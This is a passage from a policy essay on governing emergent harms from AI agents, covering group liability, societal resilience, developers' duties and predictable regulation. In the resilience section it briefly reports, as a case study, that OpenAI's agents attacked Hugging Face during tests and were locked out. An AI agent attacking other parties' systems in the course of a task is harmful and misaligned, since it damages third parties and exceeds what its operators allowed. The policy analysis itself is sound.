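Treating a group of AI agents as a separate legal entity could also shield companies from liability. If a firm's agents belong to a group that owns $100,000 and causes $10 million of damage, victims who can sue only the group will recover at most 1% of their losses. List raises the related problem that an AI system, unlike a corporation, may have no assets for a court to take. Lawmakers could require insurance and keep the firm liable for the remaining losses, but then most of the deterrence would come from the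 firm's liability.

Courts would also have to identify the group. *How to Count AIs* notes that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, making it hard to establish which one caused a harm. According to Society Speaks' *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan considers legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient and thinks the real issue is enforcement. This seems right when one company runs all the agents, because a victim can sue that company. Group liability could be more useful when agents with different owners form a lasting organisation. Franklin says that Argentina's government is considering recognising AI-run corporations, which could test the idea in practice.

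### Society's own resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting many defences downstream of the model, where people and institutions encounter its effects. In their best-known example, which concerns misuse, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. They recommend resilience more generally because it does not depend on predicting which danger will arise.

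Resilience is attractive for emergent harms because it can limit damage even when the cause is unknown. Bank regulators already require capital that can absorb losses whatever their cause. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company locked them out before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting advanced models to a few companies could reduce resilience, because many products would then share the same weaknesses.

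However, resilience can shift the burden of a harm from those who create it to those who suffer it. Hugging Face could afford a security team, but a tenant has little defence against a city-wide rent increase. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, but OpenAI's agents went from a first note about a missing file to an attack on another company in two months, a short time to build defences. Governments could pay for some protection in advance, such as backup systems and offices where people can appeal to a human, but they would have to maintain it during years when nothing went wrong.

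### Developers' duties and predictable law

Some legal scholars think that courts can adapt existing duties. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* concludes that courts would misplace responsibility if they let a developer escape liability for negligence because a harm came about in a new or complex way. Liability in such cases would give developers a reason to prevent broad types of failure, including those that involve other firms' systems.

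The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises two other arguments for using existing tools. Herbosch rejects the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and would treat flawed training data like a manufacturing defect. But Herbosch accepts that complex systems, which are where emergent harms come from, raise distinctive liability problems. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl prefer technical solutions that use the existing connections between agents and their developers.

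Predictable law also has value, because firms cannot easily comply with secret limits or with standards that change after each interim result, and small firms are least able to pay for legal advice about them. Acting early also means responding to many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a dangerous cascade occurs on one day in 1,000, and an alarm detects 90% of cascades but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. In 10,000 days, it will detect nine cascades and give about 100 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve will be real.

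That might be acceptable if each alarm paused trading for five seconds, but not if it shut down an industry for a week. A legislature could therefore specify in advance what a regulator may do on weak evidence and for how long, and require stronger evidence for anything more severe or longer-lasting. Firms would know the possible consequences even if some of the warning signs remained secret.

Such powers can coexist with strict duties on developers. Bariach and Law still consider it essential to train safe agents, and Tomašev and colleagues would admit agents to their proposed market only if they meet minimum safety standards. Engineering X's *Regulation fit for complexity* suggests combining a central regulator with self-regulation by people who have practical expertise. For a trading agent, the developer could be responsible for defects in the model, the bank for testing its agents together,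 and the exchange for halting trading.

If several parties share a duty to keep the market safe, each may leave the problem to another. Naming a safety lead helped in the sepsis experiment, and a law that gives duties to several parties would likewise need to specify who must act first when an alarm goes off.
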